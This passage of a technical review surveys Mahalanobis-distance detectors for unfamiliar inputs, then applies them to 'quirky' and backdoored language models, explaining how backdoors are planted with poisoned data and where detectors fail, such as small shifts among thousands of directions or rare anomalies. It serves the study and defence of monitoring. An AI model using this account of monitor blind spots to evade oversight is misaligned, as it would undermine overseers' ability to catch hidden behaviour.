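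A robust covariance estimate like the one Zhang and colleagues used, fitted only to the most tightly packed points, would leave out the extreme tokens in this example and recover a variance close to 1. The detector would again be sensitive to ordinary tokens, but the first token of every text would score about a million, so the method still needs a rule for which tokens to score. It also requires a subset with more tokens than coordinates and repeated calculations with a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. If the extreme coordinates are already known, dropping or clipping them usually takes less computation.

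Another option is to choose or train a model with smaller peaks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that adding gates to attention lowered the largest value in Pythia-410M from 643 to 157. In the constructed example, a peak of 157 would still give the coordinate a standard deviation of 3.6 and add about 1,890 to the extreme token's squared distance.

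## Mahalanobis distance for detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes, even an input that belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to flag these inputs, and one widely used type measures the Mahalanobis distance between an input's activations and those of the training data. This distance can be misleading even when massive activations haven't distorted the covariance matrix, because it depends on the length of an activation vector as well as its direction.

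### The detector of Lee and colleagues

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the standard version, which works on any trained classifier without retraining it:

1. Run the labelled training examples through the classifier and record the vector $f(x)$ from the layer before the output.
2. Average the vectors of each class $c$ to get its mean $\mu_c$.
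3. Subtract from each vector its own class mean, and compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all the remainders.
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest, $\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^T\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$.
5. Flag the input if this number exceeds a threshold, for example the one that 95% of familiar inputs stay below.

Sharing one covariance matrix saves data. With 100 examples per class, a separate 768-by-768 matrix for each class would have no inverse.

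In one test, the classifier had been trained to sort small images into ten categories, and the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the plain distance detected 54.5% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 32.5% for the classifier's confidence. Changing each input slightly in the direction that lowers its distance, and combining distances from several layers, raised the detection rate to 96.4%. Most later work uses the plain distance at the last layer before the output, so the 96.4% result does not indicate how well that version performs.

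Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by a link to the softmax at the end of a classifier. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities in exactly the softmax form, so the features of a softmax classifier "might also" be Gaussian. The reverse doesn't follow, however. Any class densities of the form

$$p(x\mid c) = h(x)\,e^{w_c\cdot x + a_c}$$

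lead to a softmax, because the common factor $h(x)$ cancels when one class is compared with another. An outlier detector depends on this factor, since it helps determine how common $x$ is overall. Lee and colleagues also found that choosing the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance classified images as accurately as the softmax did. That result has the same limitation, because classification depends only on comparisons between classes.

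### Why it worked on fine-tuned text classifiers

Mahalanobis distance had an early success on text in dialogue systems, which sort requests into types such as asking about the weather. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on such data and tested whether the distance could detect requests of no known type. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 types of request, it reached an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the classifier's confidence. When each detector was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar requests, the false alarm rate was 6.8% for the distance and 11.6% for confidence. The distance also did best on the other two datasets.

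Fine-tuning had made the activations well suited to the method. The 150 class means were almost perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and individual requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their class mean. The familiar data therefore lay close to a subspace with about 150 dimensions, far fewer than the model's width.

To see why this helps, write the distance in terms of principal components. If $y_i$ is the deviation from the class mean along component $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance there, then

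$$D^2 = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Each term averages 1 on the training data, however small its $\lambda_i$. If a new request deviates even slightly along a direction in which familiar requests hardly vary, the term for that direction is very large. In the fine-tuned model, unfamiliar requests stood out mainly in the components after the 150th. RoBERTa without fine-tuning didn't show this pattern.

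A monitor that keeps only the leading principal components would discard most of this signal, and shrinkage would weaken it, because both reduce the influence of directions with little variance.

Podolskiy and colleagues also tried a version with one mean for all the data, which needs no class labels when fitting the detector. It did about as well and held up better with less training data. This may be because differences between classes mostly add variance to the leading components and leave the later ones unchanged. Labels still affected the results, because the model had been fine-tuned with them, which shaped its activations.

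Unfamiliar requests were still difficult to detect when they were close in meaning to a known type. For example, the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" because the system could send text messages, even though it could not read them.

### When the chi-square threshold fails

The chi-square threshold of 862, meant to flag 1% of normal inputs in 768 dimensions, assumes that the mean and covariance are known exactly. With estimated parameters, it can be badly wrong even for perfectly Gaussian data. CLINC150 has 15,000 training requests, or 100 per class. If the 150 classes were Gaussian and well separated, the squared distance of a new, familiar request would follow

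$$D^2 \sim 15{,}000\left(1+\tfrac{1}{100}\right)\frac{\chi^2_{768}}{\chi^2_{14{,}083}},$$

where the two chi-square variables are independent. Its average is about 826 instead of 768, so a threshold of 862 would flag roughly 20% of familiar requests. Measuring the threshold on familiar data that played no part in the fit avoids this error.

A second error remains however much data there is. Suppose normal activations are $x = s\,g$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian vector in 768 dimensions and $s^2$ is 0.5 for half the inputs and 1.5 for the rest. The average of $s^2$ is 1, so the covariance matrix is the identity. Each coordinate has a kurtosis of 3.75, lower than that of a logistic distribution. Yet the threshold of 862 flags essentially every input with $s^2 = 1.5$, which is half of all normal inputs.

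The false-alarm rate is easy to fix with a measured threshold of about 1,276, which only 1% of normal inputs exceed. But changing the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. An anomaly might have the smaller scale and also be shifted by 15 along one direction. Normal inputs of that scale have a standard deviation of only 0.71 along this direction, so the shift is 21 standard deviations.

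| Input | Average $D^2$ | Share above 862 | Share above 1,276 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal, smaller scale | 384 | 0% | 0% |
| Normal, larger scale | 1,152 | About 100% | 2% |
| Anomaly, smaller scale | 609 | 0% | 0% |

The anomalies score higher than nearly all the smaller-scale normal inputs and lower than nearly all the larger-scale ones. The AUROC is therefore about 0.5, no better than guessing, and no threshold can separate the anomalies from the normal inputs.

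The Mahalanobis distance still ranks inputs correctly by density, as it does for any scale mixture, but in high dimensions density is a poor measure of how unusual an input is. For example, the zero vector has the highest density, even though no ordinary input is close to it.

### Feature length in 44 image models

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found the same problem in real image classifiers. They compared models by the share of unfamiliar images each detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. They call this the false-positive rate because they count familiar images as positive, but for a safety monitor it is the rate of missed anomalies. The threshold comes from the data, so a high rate means the detector ranks images poorly, not merely that the cutoff is wrong.

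The detector missed 58.2% of the unfamiliar photographs in the NINCO dataset with the SwinV2-B model. It missed 31.3% with a vision transformer (ViT) trained using the augreg recipe, although this ViT was the less accurate classifier.

To find out why, Müller and Hein examined the lengths, or norms, of the activation vectors. In high dimensions, Gaussian vectors from one class should all have nearly the same length. For example, vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions have an average length of about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The lengths of SwinV2-B's activation vectors varied greatly, both between classes and within them, while vectors drawn from the Gaussians fitted to them varied little in length. In the augreg ViT, the lengths were roughly as expected for Gaussian vectors.

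Müller and Hein also made quantile plots, which compare the sorted values along a direction with those expected from a Gaussian. The plots for SwinV2-B and another model, DeiT3, show heavy tails in all three directions tested. They combine all the classes after subtracting each class's mean, so part of the effect could come from classes that are each Gaussian but differ in variance. The differences in variance measured in SwinV2-B would alone give a kurtosis of about 3.8 in a typical direction. The variation in length within single classes is therefore clearer evidence against the Gaussian model.

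In SwinV2-B, longer vectors got higher anomaly scores, whether the image was familiar or not. Müller and Hein showed that length itself affects detection by multiplying the vectors of unfamiliar images by a constant and leaving the familiar ones unchanged. The detector caught every unfamiliar image when their vectors were twice the original length. It missed all of them when the vectors were shrunk to about half their length, and also when they were shrunk to zero.

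Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each vector by its own length,

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|},$$

both when fitting the means and covariance and when scoring new inputs. The table shows its effect on NINCO. The mismatch columns give the average squared relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance, which would be zero if the shared covariance fitted every class.

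| Model | Missed, original | Missed, unit length | Mismatch, original | Mismatch, unit length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| DeiT3-B | 52.5% | 38.8% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 30.3% | 22.4% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 69.8% | 45.9% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 31.3% | 35.7% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Mahalanobis++ lowered the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 models and five sets of unfamiliar images. It improved on the original distance in every model except two augreg ViTs and a ResNet-50. The gain was smaller for relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant that subtracts the distance to a broader reference distribution, where the average fell from 41.8% to 38.9%.

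The two ViTs in the table started from the same pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning. The augreg2 version is slightly more accurate but misses more than twice as many anomalies, so classification accuracy doesn't show whether activations suit this detector. The variance mismatch alone doesn't show this either, since ConvNeXtV2-B has nearly the same mismatch as SwinV2-B but about half its miss rate.

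Scaling to unit length also fixed failures on very simple images, such as noise or a single colour. Of 17 such tests, the original distance failed 10 with SwinV2-B and 14 with a ViT based on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. With unit-length vectors, it passed all of them. Images with little variation often produce small activations, which the original detector classifies as familiar. But natural photographs of unfamiliar objects tend to have longer vectors than familiar images, so a short vector is not a reliable sign of an anomaly.

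Even where scaling helped, some classes still got more than their share of false alarms. When the detector wrongly rejected 5% of familiar test images, the errors came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after. Rejecting 5% of 50,000 images at random, with the images split evenly among the classes, would affect about 920 classes.

Scaling activations to unit length can help only if familiar activations are more common in some directions than in others. In the example with identity covariance, every direction is equally common, so every input would get the same score after scaling. Suppose instead that half of the 768 coordinates have a variance of 1 and the other half 0.01, again multiplied by an $s^2$ of 0.5 or 1.5. Anomalies have an $s^2$ of 0.5, but their variance in the low-variance half is doubled. Their original scores average 576, between the two normal groups at 384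 and 1,152, which again gives an AUROC of about 0.5. After scaling to unit length, normal inputs score about 768 and anomalies about 1,140, with almost no overlap.

### Would unit length work for language models?

All 44 models classify images, so these results don't establish that the correction works for language models. Outlier dimensions could make it ineffective because they can account for almost all of a vector's length. For example, XLNet's dominant coordinate has a mean of 180. If it stayed at that value while the other 767 coordinates had a variance of 0.5 on some inputs and 1.5 on others, the vectors would have lengths of about 181 and 183. Dividing by these lengths would leave the ratio between the two variances almost unchanged.

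An outlier dimension that varies would cause a different error. If its value fell from 180 to 90, the vector's length would roughly halve, and dividing by the length would nearly double all the other coordinates, even though only the outlier had changed.

Standardising each coordinate before computing the length would prevent both problems, since no single coordinate could dominate. Full whitening would remove the score of a detector with a single mean, because the length of a whitened vector is its Mahalanobis distance and the vector would be divided by that length. Standardising keeps the correlations between coordinates, which the detector can still use.

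Whether a correction is needed also depends on how the vectors are produced. BERT and RoBERTa normalise at the end of every layer, which limits how much the lengths of token vectors vary. This may be one reason the original distance worked well for Podolskiy and colleagues. GPT-2's residual stream has no such limit. Even in BERT, averaging over tokens can bring the variation back, because the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the average of vectors that point in similar directions.

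### Subtracting a background distance

Researchers have tested a different correction on text. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) introduced relative Mahalanobis distance for classifiers. It subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together from the distance to the nearest class. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, adapted it to models that summarise or translate text, which have no classes. They averaged the final-layer vectors of the input tokens and computed

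$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = D^2_{\text{domain}}(z) - D^2_{\text{background}}(z),$$

where one Gaussian describes the training domain and the other a broad collection of web text. Apart from a constant, this is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. A high score means that the text fits the background better than the training domain.

The summariser was trained on BBC articles and the translator on a standard English–French dataset. Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression classifier to separate domain text from background text. The table shows the AUROC of each method on the input vectors.

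| Unfamiliar text | Original distance | Relative distance | Trained classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summarisation: CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| Summarisation: Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Translation: 2014 news test | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 |
| Translation: Reddit comments | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| Translation: legal text | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 |

Relative distance helped most where the unfamiliar text resembled the training data. Legal text was an exception, and relative distance did worse than guessing on it. Legal text may have looked familiar because it shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did.

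The comparison slightly favours the newer methods, because both use background text that the original distance does not use. The trained classifier often did better than relative distance, and it doesn't require Gaussian data. But it gave similar scores to articles from other news publishers and to casual dialogue, whereas relative distance placed the articles between BBC news and dialogue. This ordering is useful if a system should still summarise moderately unfamiliar text.

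Suppose domain activations have unit variance in all 768 directions, and background activations differ only in having a variance of 2 in 68 of them. The original distance separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.88, because random variation in the other 700 directions obscures the difference. Subtracting the background distance cancels the contribution of those 700 directions and raises the AUROC to 0.998.

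If each input is also multiplied by a random scale, with $s^2$ equal to 0.5 or 1.5, the original distance has an AUROC of about 0.69. Relative distance computed with the same two covariance matrices raises it to only 0.76. The scale still multiplies the components along the remaining directions, so relative distance doesn't replace a correction for vector length.

### Text that forms several clusters

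Examples for a classifier can be grouped by their labels, but a model that generates text has no such labels, so a single mean can fall between clusters. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) plotted the activations of translation models along two principal components and found several clusters, with the fitted mean away from their centres.

Suppose familiar activations form two equal clusters, centred at 10 and −10 along one direction. Each cluster has unit variance in that direction and in 767 others. A single Gaussian fitted to both clusters has a variance of 101 along the first direction. An input at the midpoint is ten standard deviations from either cluster's centre, but its average score is 767, compared with 768 for normal inputs. With a separate mean for each cluster, the midpoint's average score rises to 867 and the AUROC rises from about 0.49 to 0.96. Even then,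 a threshold of 862 would miss almost half of these anomalies, because the other 767 directions add so much random variation.

In tests, the single Gaussian was less accurate than the best alternatives but still useful. Darrin and colleagues compared it with scores based on the model's predicted word probabilities.

| Change in the input | Mahalanobis AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Different language | 0.92 | 0.95 |
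| Different subject area | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Different kind of dialogue | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| German input to BLOOMZ, a multilingual model | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The plots make clusters a plausible cause of the gap, but they don't show how much of the gap is due to clusters. The competing scores also use different information, which could be why they do better. Li and colleagues gained little from fitting several Gaussians to the activations of BERT-like models, which is some evidence that clusters are not always the main problem.

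Darrin and colleagues also measured whether removing flagged inputs improved the remaining translations. When the subject area changed, the Mahalanobis detector removed 63% of the unfamiliar text and 20% of the familiar text. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell slightly from 46.2 to 45.4 after the removal. The models translated much of the unfamiliar text well, so detecting it accurately was not a reliable way to find translation errors.

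### Scoring each layer separately

A detector's results also depend on the layer it uses. When Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each layer and compared acceptable with unacceptable sentences, accuracy peaked at layer 9 in BERT, layer 11 in RoBERTa and layer 6 in XLNet. Accuracy dropped sharply at the last layer of all three models, perhaps because that layer is specialised for predicting words.

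Their sentence score is the sum of the scores of all tokens, so longer sentences usually score higher. This hardly matters in their tests, which compare each unacceptable sentence with an acceptable one that differs by a word or two. The paired sentences also share much else that affects the score, including their subject and most of their vocabulary. A monitor that must judge a single sentence has no matching sentence to compare it with, so it would probably be less accurate.

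In RoBERTa, grammatical errors such as "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" raised the score in earlier layers than errors of meaning such as "Amanda was respected by some picture" did. A monitor that uses only one layer could therefore miss anomalies detectable in another.

Grammatical but implausible sentences, such as "The customer served the waitress", didn't raise the score at any intermediate layer. The models' final word predictions still distinguished them from plausible ones about as well as they did for the other kinds of anomaly. The models thus had enough information to recognise the implausible sentences, but that information did not move the activations away from the centre of the fitted Gaussian.

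## Mahalanobis detectors on quirky and backdoored language models

A model can process an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way, for instance because someone has trained it to misbehave whenever a certain word appears. In 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection for such cases. A detector learns how a model internally processes trusted inputs, then flags later inputs that the model processes differently. The detector needs no examples of the misbehaviour, so Mahalanobis distance is a natural first choice.

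### Alice, Bob and the easy questions

To test the idea, researchers need models that misbehave on known inputs. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 of them by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follow a faulty rule when it contains "Bob". In the addition questions, the Bob rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model should mark 12 + 14 = 36 as correct. In questions about whether one sentence contradicts another, the rule checks only whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

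Bob's rules are wrong in a consistent way but sometimes give the right answer, so his answers resemble the errors of a model that has learned a plausible shortcut more than they resemble random noise.

The detector is fitted only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set, and must then distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. This imitates situations where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not hard ones. It also means that the normal test data, Alice's hard questions, differ from the data used to fit the detector.

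Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer on Alice's easy questions and fitted their Gaussian to the probes' outputs instead of raw activations. Each layer contributed one number, so the Gaussian for a 32-layer model had 32 dimensions instead of 4,096. The Mahalanobis distance in this space had an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. The detector was nearly perfect on most question sets and weaker on three (capital cities, book authors and the science questions of SciQ) where the models hardly distinguished Bob from Alice.

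Subtracting a background distance had helped with summarisation and translation but did not help here. A simplified version of relative Mahalanobis distance scored 0.88 to 0.91.

### Sixteen names on each side

In the original test, every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by responding only to the unfamiliar name, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

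Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, closed it by replacing the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The models learned all 32 during fine-tuning. The trusted data contained only four of the Alice-like names, and the test data used twelve others from each group, so every test name was new to the detector.

The extra names made detection with Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's raw activations no better, and often much worse, on every question set except modular addition. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that the 2023 detector's performance also dropped significantly, although a good probe should ignore which name appears in the prompt. The detector's original 0.95 probably came partly from the names.

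Johnston and colleagues also compared questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer with questions on which they differ. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 when they agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. The detector therefore responds to something about the Bob-like prompts other than a wrong answer, which could be the faulty rule or just the model's representation of which group the name belongs to.

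### Replacing the Gaussian

Johnston and colleagues tried many other detectors on the same models, so their paper comes closest to testing the Gaussian assumption in this setting. If the shape of the distribution were the main obstacle, a method that doesn't assume a Gaussian should succeed where Mahalanobis distance fails.

The local outlier factor, one such method, compares how crowded the space is around a new activation with how crowded it is around that activation's nearest neighbours in the trusted data. An activation in a sparse spot next to a dense cluster gets a high score. The method never fits a distribution, so the trusted data can form any number of clusters of any shape.

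The local outlier factor did slightly better than Mahalanobis distance on average, with 0.846 against 0.816 on Mistral and 0.762 against 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. This advantage is doubtful. The 0.846 combines scores from all layers, but the detailed Mistral results contain no combined score for Mahalanobis distance, so the two figures may not be comparable. When each layer counts separately, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.757 over nine question sets and the local outlier factor averages 0.749. In EleutherAI's earlier Mistral results, which combine layers for both methods, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.871 against 0.846 for the local outlier factor and was the best of all the detectors that score one input at a time.

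Johnston and colleagues say they excluded question sets on which a model had not learned Bob's behaviour, and for Llama they name SciQ and the questions about hemispheres. But the published Llama averages match the detailed results only if both sets are included. Without them, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.816 and the local outlier factor 0.808.

The table shows where the Llama detectors succeed. The last two columns are averages of the detailed results, with scores combined across layers.

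| Detector | All ten sets | Five arithmetic sets | Five other sets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.489 |
| Local outlier factor, activations | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis distance, flow outputs | 0.737 | 0.993 | 0.480 |
| Laplace density, flow outputs | 0.581 | 0.659 | 0.503 |
| New features of a sparse autoencoder | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.477 |

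A sparse autoencoder expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The detector in the last row counts the features that are active on a test input but were never active on a trusted input. It uses no covariance matrix, yet it succeeds and fails on the same tasks as Mahalanobis distance.

The AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor have a correlation of 0.97 across combinations of question set and layer. For Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder features, the correlation is 0.99. The detectors therefore tend to do well or badly on the same tasks, but they don't necessarily flag the same inputs.

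A normalising flow is an invertible function that a network learns so that its outputs follow a simple, known distribution. Because the function is invertible, we can compute the density of any activation from the density of its output and how much the function stretches space there. In principle, a flow can describe clusters, heavy tails and hidden dependence. Johnston and colleagues trained their flow on the original Llama model, before the quirky fine-tuning. The flow's target distribution was a Laplace, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

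Refitting a mean and covariance to the flow's outputs on trusted data gave 0.737, almost the same as for raw activations, even though the flow had drastically changed the shape of the distribution. This isn't a perfect test, because a flow with a Gaussian target would have suited Mahalanobis distance better.

The flow's own density did much worse. On the addition questions, Mahalanobis distance on the flow's outputs separated Bob from Alice with an AUROC of 0.999, while the Laplace density scored 0.489 on the same outputs. The outputs therefore contained the information needed to tell the two apart. The choice of reference data probably mattered far more than the flexibility of the distribution, because the density describes activations of the original model, whereas the Mahalanobis detector was fitted to Alice's easy questions.

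The comparison with the local outlier factor is limited because that method usually uses unwhitened distances, which oversized coordinates can dominate. The two methods might therefore fail on the same task for different reasons. The autoencoder results make this less likely, since counting new features doesn't depend on how large any coordinate is.

Clusters don't seem to be the main cause either. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on questions about city populations and found clear clusters at layer 1, which matched none of the known categories (true or false, easy or hard, Alice or Bob). A single Gaussian is therefore the wrong model of these activations. But the local outlier factor can handle clusters, and this helped it little.

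### One shifted direction among 4,096

A better predictor of success was how far apart the two groups lie. Johnston and colleagues measured this at each layer as

$$S = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of both groups together and its trace is the total variance. No detector did well where $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. SciQ was the notable exception.

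Perfectly Gaussian data would produce almost the same pattern. Suppose that Alice's activations are standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the width of both models, and that Bob's differ only by a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations in one direction. The shift adds $\delta^2$ to Bob's average squared distance. Random variation in the other directions gives individual squared distances a standard deviation of about 90, so a small shift is hard to detect.

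| Separation $S$ | Shift $\delta$ | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance | AUROC along the shifted direction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 6.4 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 20.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The close match with the measured limits is partly luck, since real activations don't have equal variance in every direction. But the calculation shows that these failures don't require heavy tails, clusters or any other departure from a Gaussian. A Mahalanobis detector with the correct distribution would still miss a shift of six standard deviations most of the time, because it adds up deviations in 4,096 directions and gives no extra weight to the one that matters.

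The calculation also suggests why the 2023 detector did well. In 32 dimensions, the same shift of 6.4 gives an AUROC of about 0.99. Reducing the activations to probe outputs removes most of the random variation, which helps as long as the reduction preserves Bob's shift.

The shape of the activation distribution explains little of the failure on quirky models. The failure comes more from the small separation between Alice and Bob relative to other variation, and from the mismatch between easy and hard questions.

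The mismatch was worst on SciQ, where the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Llama's activations changed with the answer, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.365, so it tended to rank Alice's questions as more anomalous than Bob's. A better density estimate would not fix this, because the trusted data don't represent normal behaviour on the test.

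AUROC doesn't show a second effect of the mismatch, because it compares Bob's hard questions only with Alice's hard questions. EleutherAI's plots of the population questions show Alice's easy and hard questions clearly separated along one principal component at layer 16. If difficulty moved every activation by 20 standard deviations in one direction, hard questions would have an average squared distance of about 4,500, and about 97% of Alice's would exceed the 1% chi-square threshold of 4,310. The detector might still rank Bob's hard questions above Alice's, but it would flag nearly every hard question. Mallen and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold could be difficult for this reason.

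Detection also depends, though not consistently, on the strength of Bob's behaviour, which Johnston and colleagues measured by how much swapping the names changed a model's answers. Llama was generally less quirky than Mistral on the question sets where detection failed. But its answers to the sentiment questions depended strongly on the name, and Mahalanobis distance still scored only 0.541. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging, because a model could apparently develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

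### Features other than activations

Other parts of the model contain some of the missing information. Johnston and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one attention head produced its average output instead of its actual one, and used these estimates as the detector's input.

On Mistral's questions about contradictory sentences, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on attribution features and 0.513 on activations, with layers combined in both cases. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.908 on attribution features and averaged 0.549 across the individual layers' activations. Both methods did far better on attribution features, so the choice of input limited detection on this task, not the Gaussian assumption.

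The gain didn't extend to the other tasks. On Llama, attribution features did no better overall than activations, and simply combining the two kinds of features didn't help on Mistral. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

### Quantum entropy and SPECTRE

Scoring a whole batch of test inputs together worked better. A detector can then look for the direction in which the batch differs from the trusted data, instead of giving every direction equal weight.

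Johnston and colleagues did this with a quantum entropy score (the name comes from a measure of entropy for matrices in quantum physics). They whitened the test activations with the trusted data's covariance. If the test inputs were like the trusted ones, their covariance matrix $C$ would now be close to the identity, so a direction with a variance well above 1 contains something new. With $z$ for a whitened activation measured from the trusted mean, one form of the score is

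$$q(z) = \frac{z^T Q\,z}{\mathrm{tr}\,Q}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{C-I}{\|C\|-1}\right),$$

where $\|C\|$ is the largest variance in any direction. When $\alpha$ is 0, $Q$ is the identity and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. When $\alpha$ is very large, only the direction of greatest excess variance counts. Values in between give extra weight to every direction with excess variance.

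When the shift is 6.4 standard deviations and half of the test inputs are Bob's, the variance along the shifted direction is about 11, compared with 1 in every other direction. With $\alpha = 4$, the shifted direction gets about 55 times the weight of any other. If the detector used the exact $C$, the AUROC would rise from 0.63 to above 0.999.

Quantum entropy averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, higher than any detector that scored inputs one at a time. On Llama's sentiment questions it scored 0.789, compared with 0.541 for Mahalanobis distance. It was still close to chance on the population questions, at 0.538.

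Quantum entropy depends on having many similar anomalies, which these tests provide because Bob uses the same faulty rule throughout each question set. If only 1% of inputs had the shift, it would add 0.4 to the variance in that direction. In a batch of 1,000 inputs with 4,096 dimensions, random fluctuation alone raises the largest measured variance to about 9, which would hide the shift. If 50% of inputs had it, the largest measured variance would be about 16. Quantum entropy is therefore more useful for reviewing a large collection of past inputs than for stopping the first harmful one.

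The score comes from SPECTRE, a backdoor defence that Jonathan Hayase and co-workers published in 2021. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input activates, and attackers can plant one by adding poisoned examples to the training data. SPECTRE is designed to find those examples when they are rare and no trusted data exist, so it has to estimate the covariance of the clean data from a mixture that includes the poisoned examples.

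A few poisoned examples can inflate the variance along some direction, but this can't be detected from the variance alone. If clean data are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ along a direction, their squared deviations have variance $2\sigma^4$, because the kurtosis is 3. A larger value suggests contamination, and a robust estimator can remove or down-weight extreme examples until the relation holds. Estimators of this kind have their strongest guarantees when the clean data are Gaussian. If the clean activations are a scale mixture with a kurtosis of 76, the same check would indicate contamination in every direction, and the estimator could discard legitimate examples.

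Johnston and colleagues avoided this step because they could calculate the covariance directly from trusted data. Their version uses only means and covariances, so its good results on Mistral don't show that SPECTRE's Gaussian theory holds for language models.

### Backdoored text classifiers

Mahalanobis distance has worked much better on backdoors in text classifiers. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested it on BERT, BART, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They trained each model to classify reviews or news, with a backdoor that made it predict a label the attacker chose. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure.

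Hu and colleagues' detector combines two scores. The first is an input's Mahalanobis distance from the mean of clean inputs, using a shrunk covariance matrix, at the three layers that best separate the classes in clean data. For the second, the detector stacks the changes in the input's activation from each layer to the next into a matrix and divides the largest singular value by the sum of all the singular values. A high ratio means that one direction dominates the changes, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign of a backdoor.

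The average AUROC was 0.981 over three datasets. In an ablation with three of the models and all four triggers on movie reviews, dropping the second score and keeping only the Mahalanobis distance changed the result by less than 0.015 in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was BART with the rare-word trigger, where the result fell from 0.993 to 0.857.

The choice of layers had a larger effect. The table gives the AUROC of the full detector for the rare-word trigger.

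| Layers used | BERT | BART | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First half | 0.881 | 0.585 | 0.513 |
| Last half | 0.998 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| All | 0.996 | 0.747 | 0.800 |
| Three selected layers | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.944 |

On LLaMA, changing only the layers took the same Gaussian method from chance to a good result. But the selection rule isn't always best. For the sentence-structure trigger on LLaMA, using the last half of the layers gave a score of 0.989, while using the selected three gave 0.929.

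Hu and colleagues set their threshold to reject 5% of held-out clean inputs. On the test data, the detector rejected 5.9% of clean inputs and accepted 6.3% of poisoned ones. The rejection rate on clean inputs was close to the target, and setting the threshold this way required no assumption about Gaussian tails.

These conditions favour the detector. Fine-tuning a classifier groups its activations by label, which also helped Podolskiy and colleagues. Every poisoned input in these tests pushes the model towards the same label. One training example in five contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to learn a distinct response to it.

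### A trigger that depends on context

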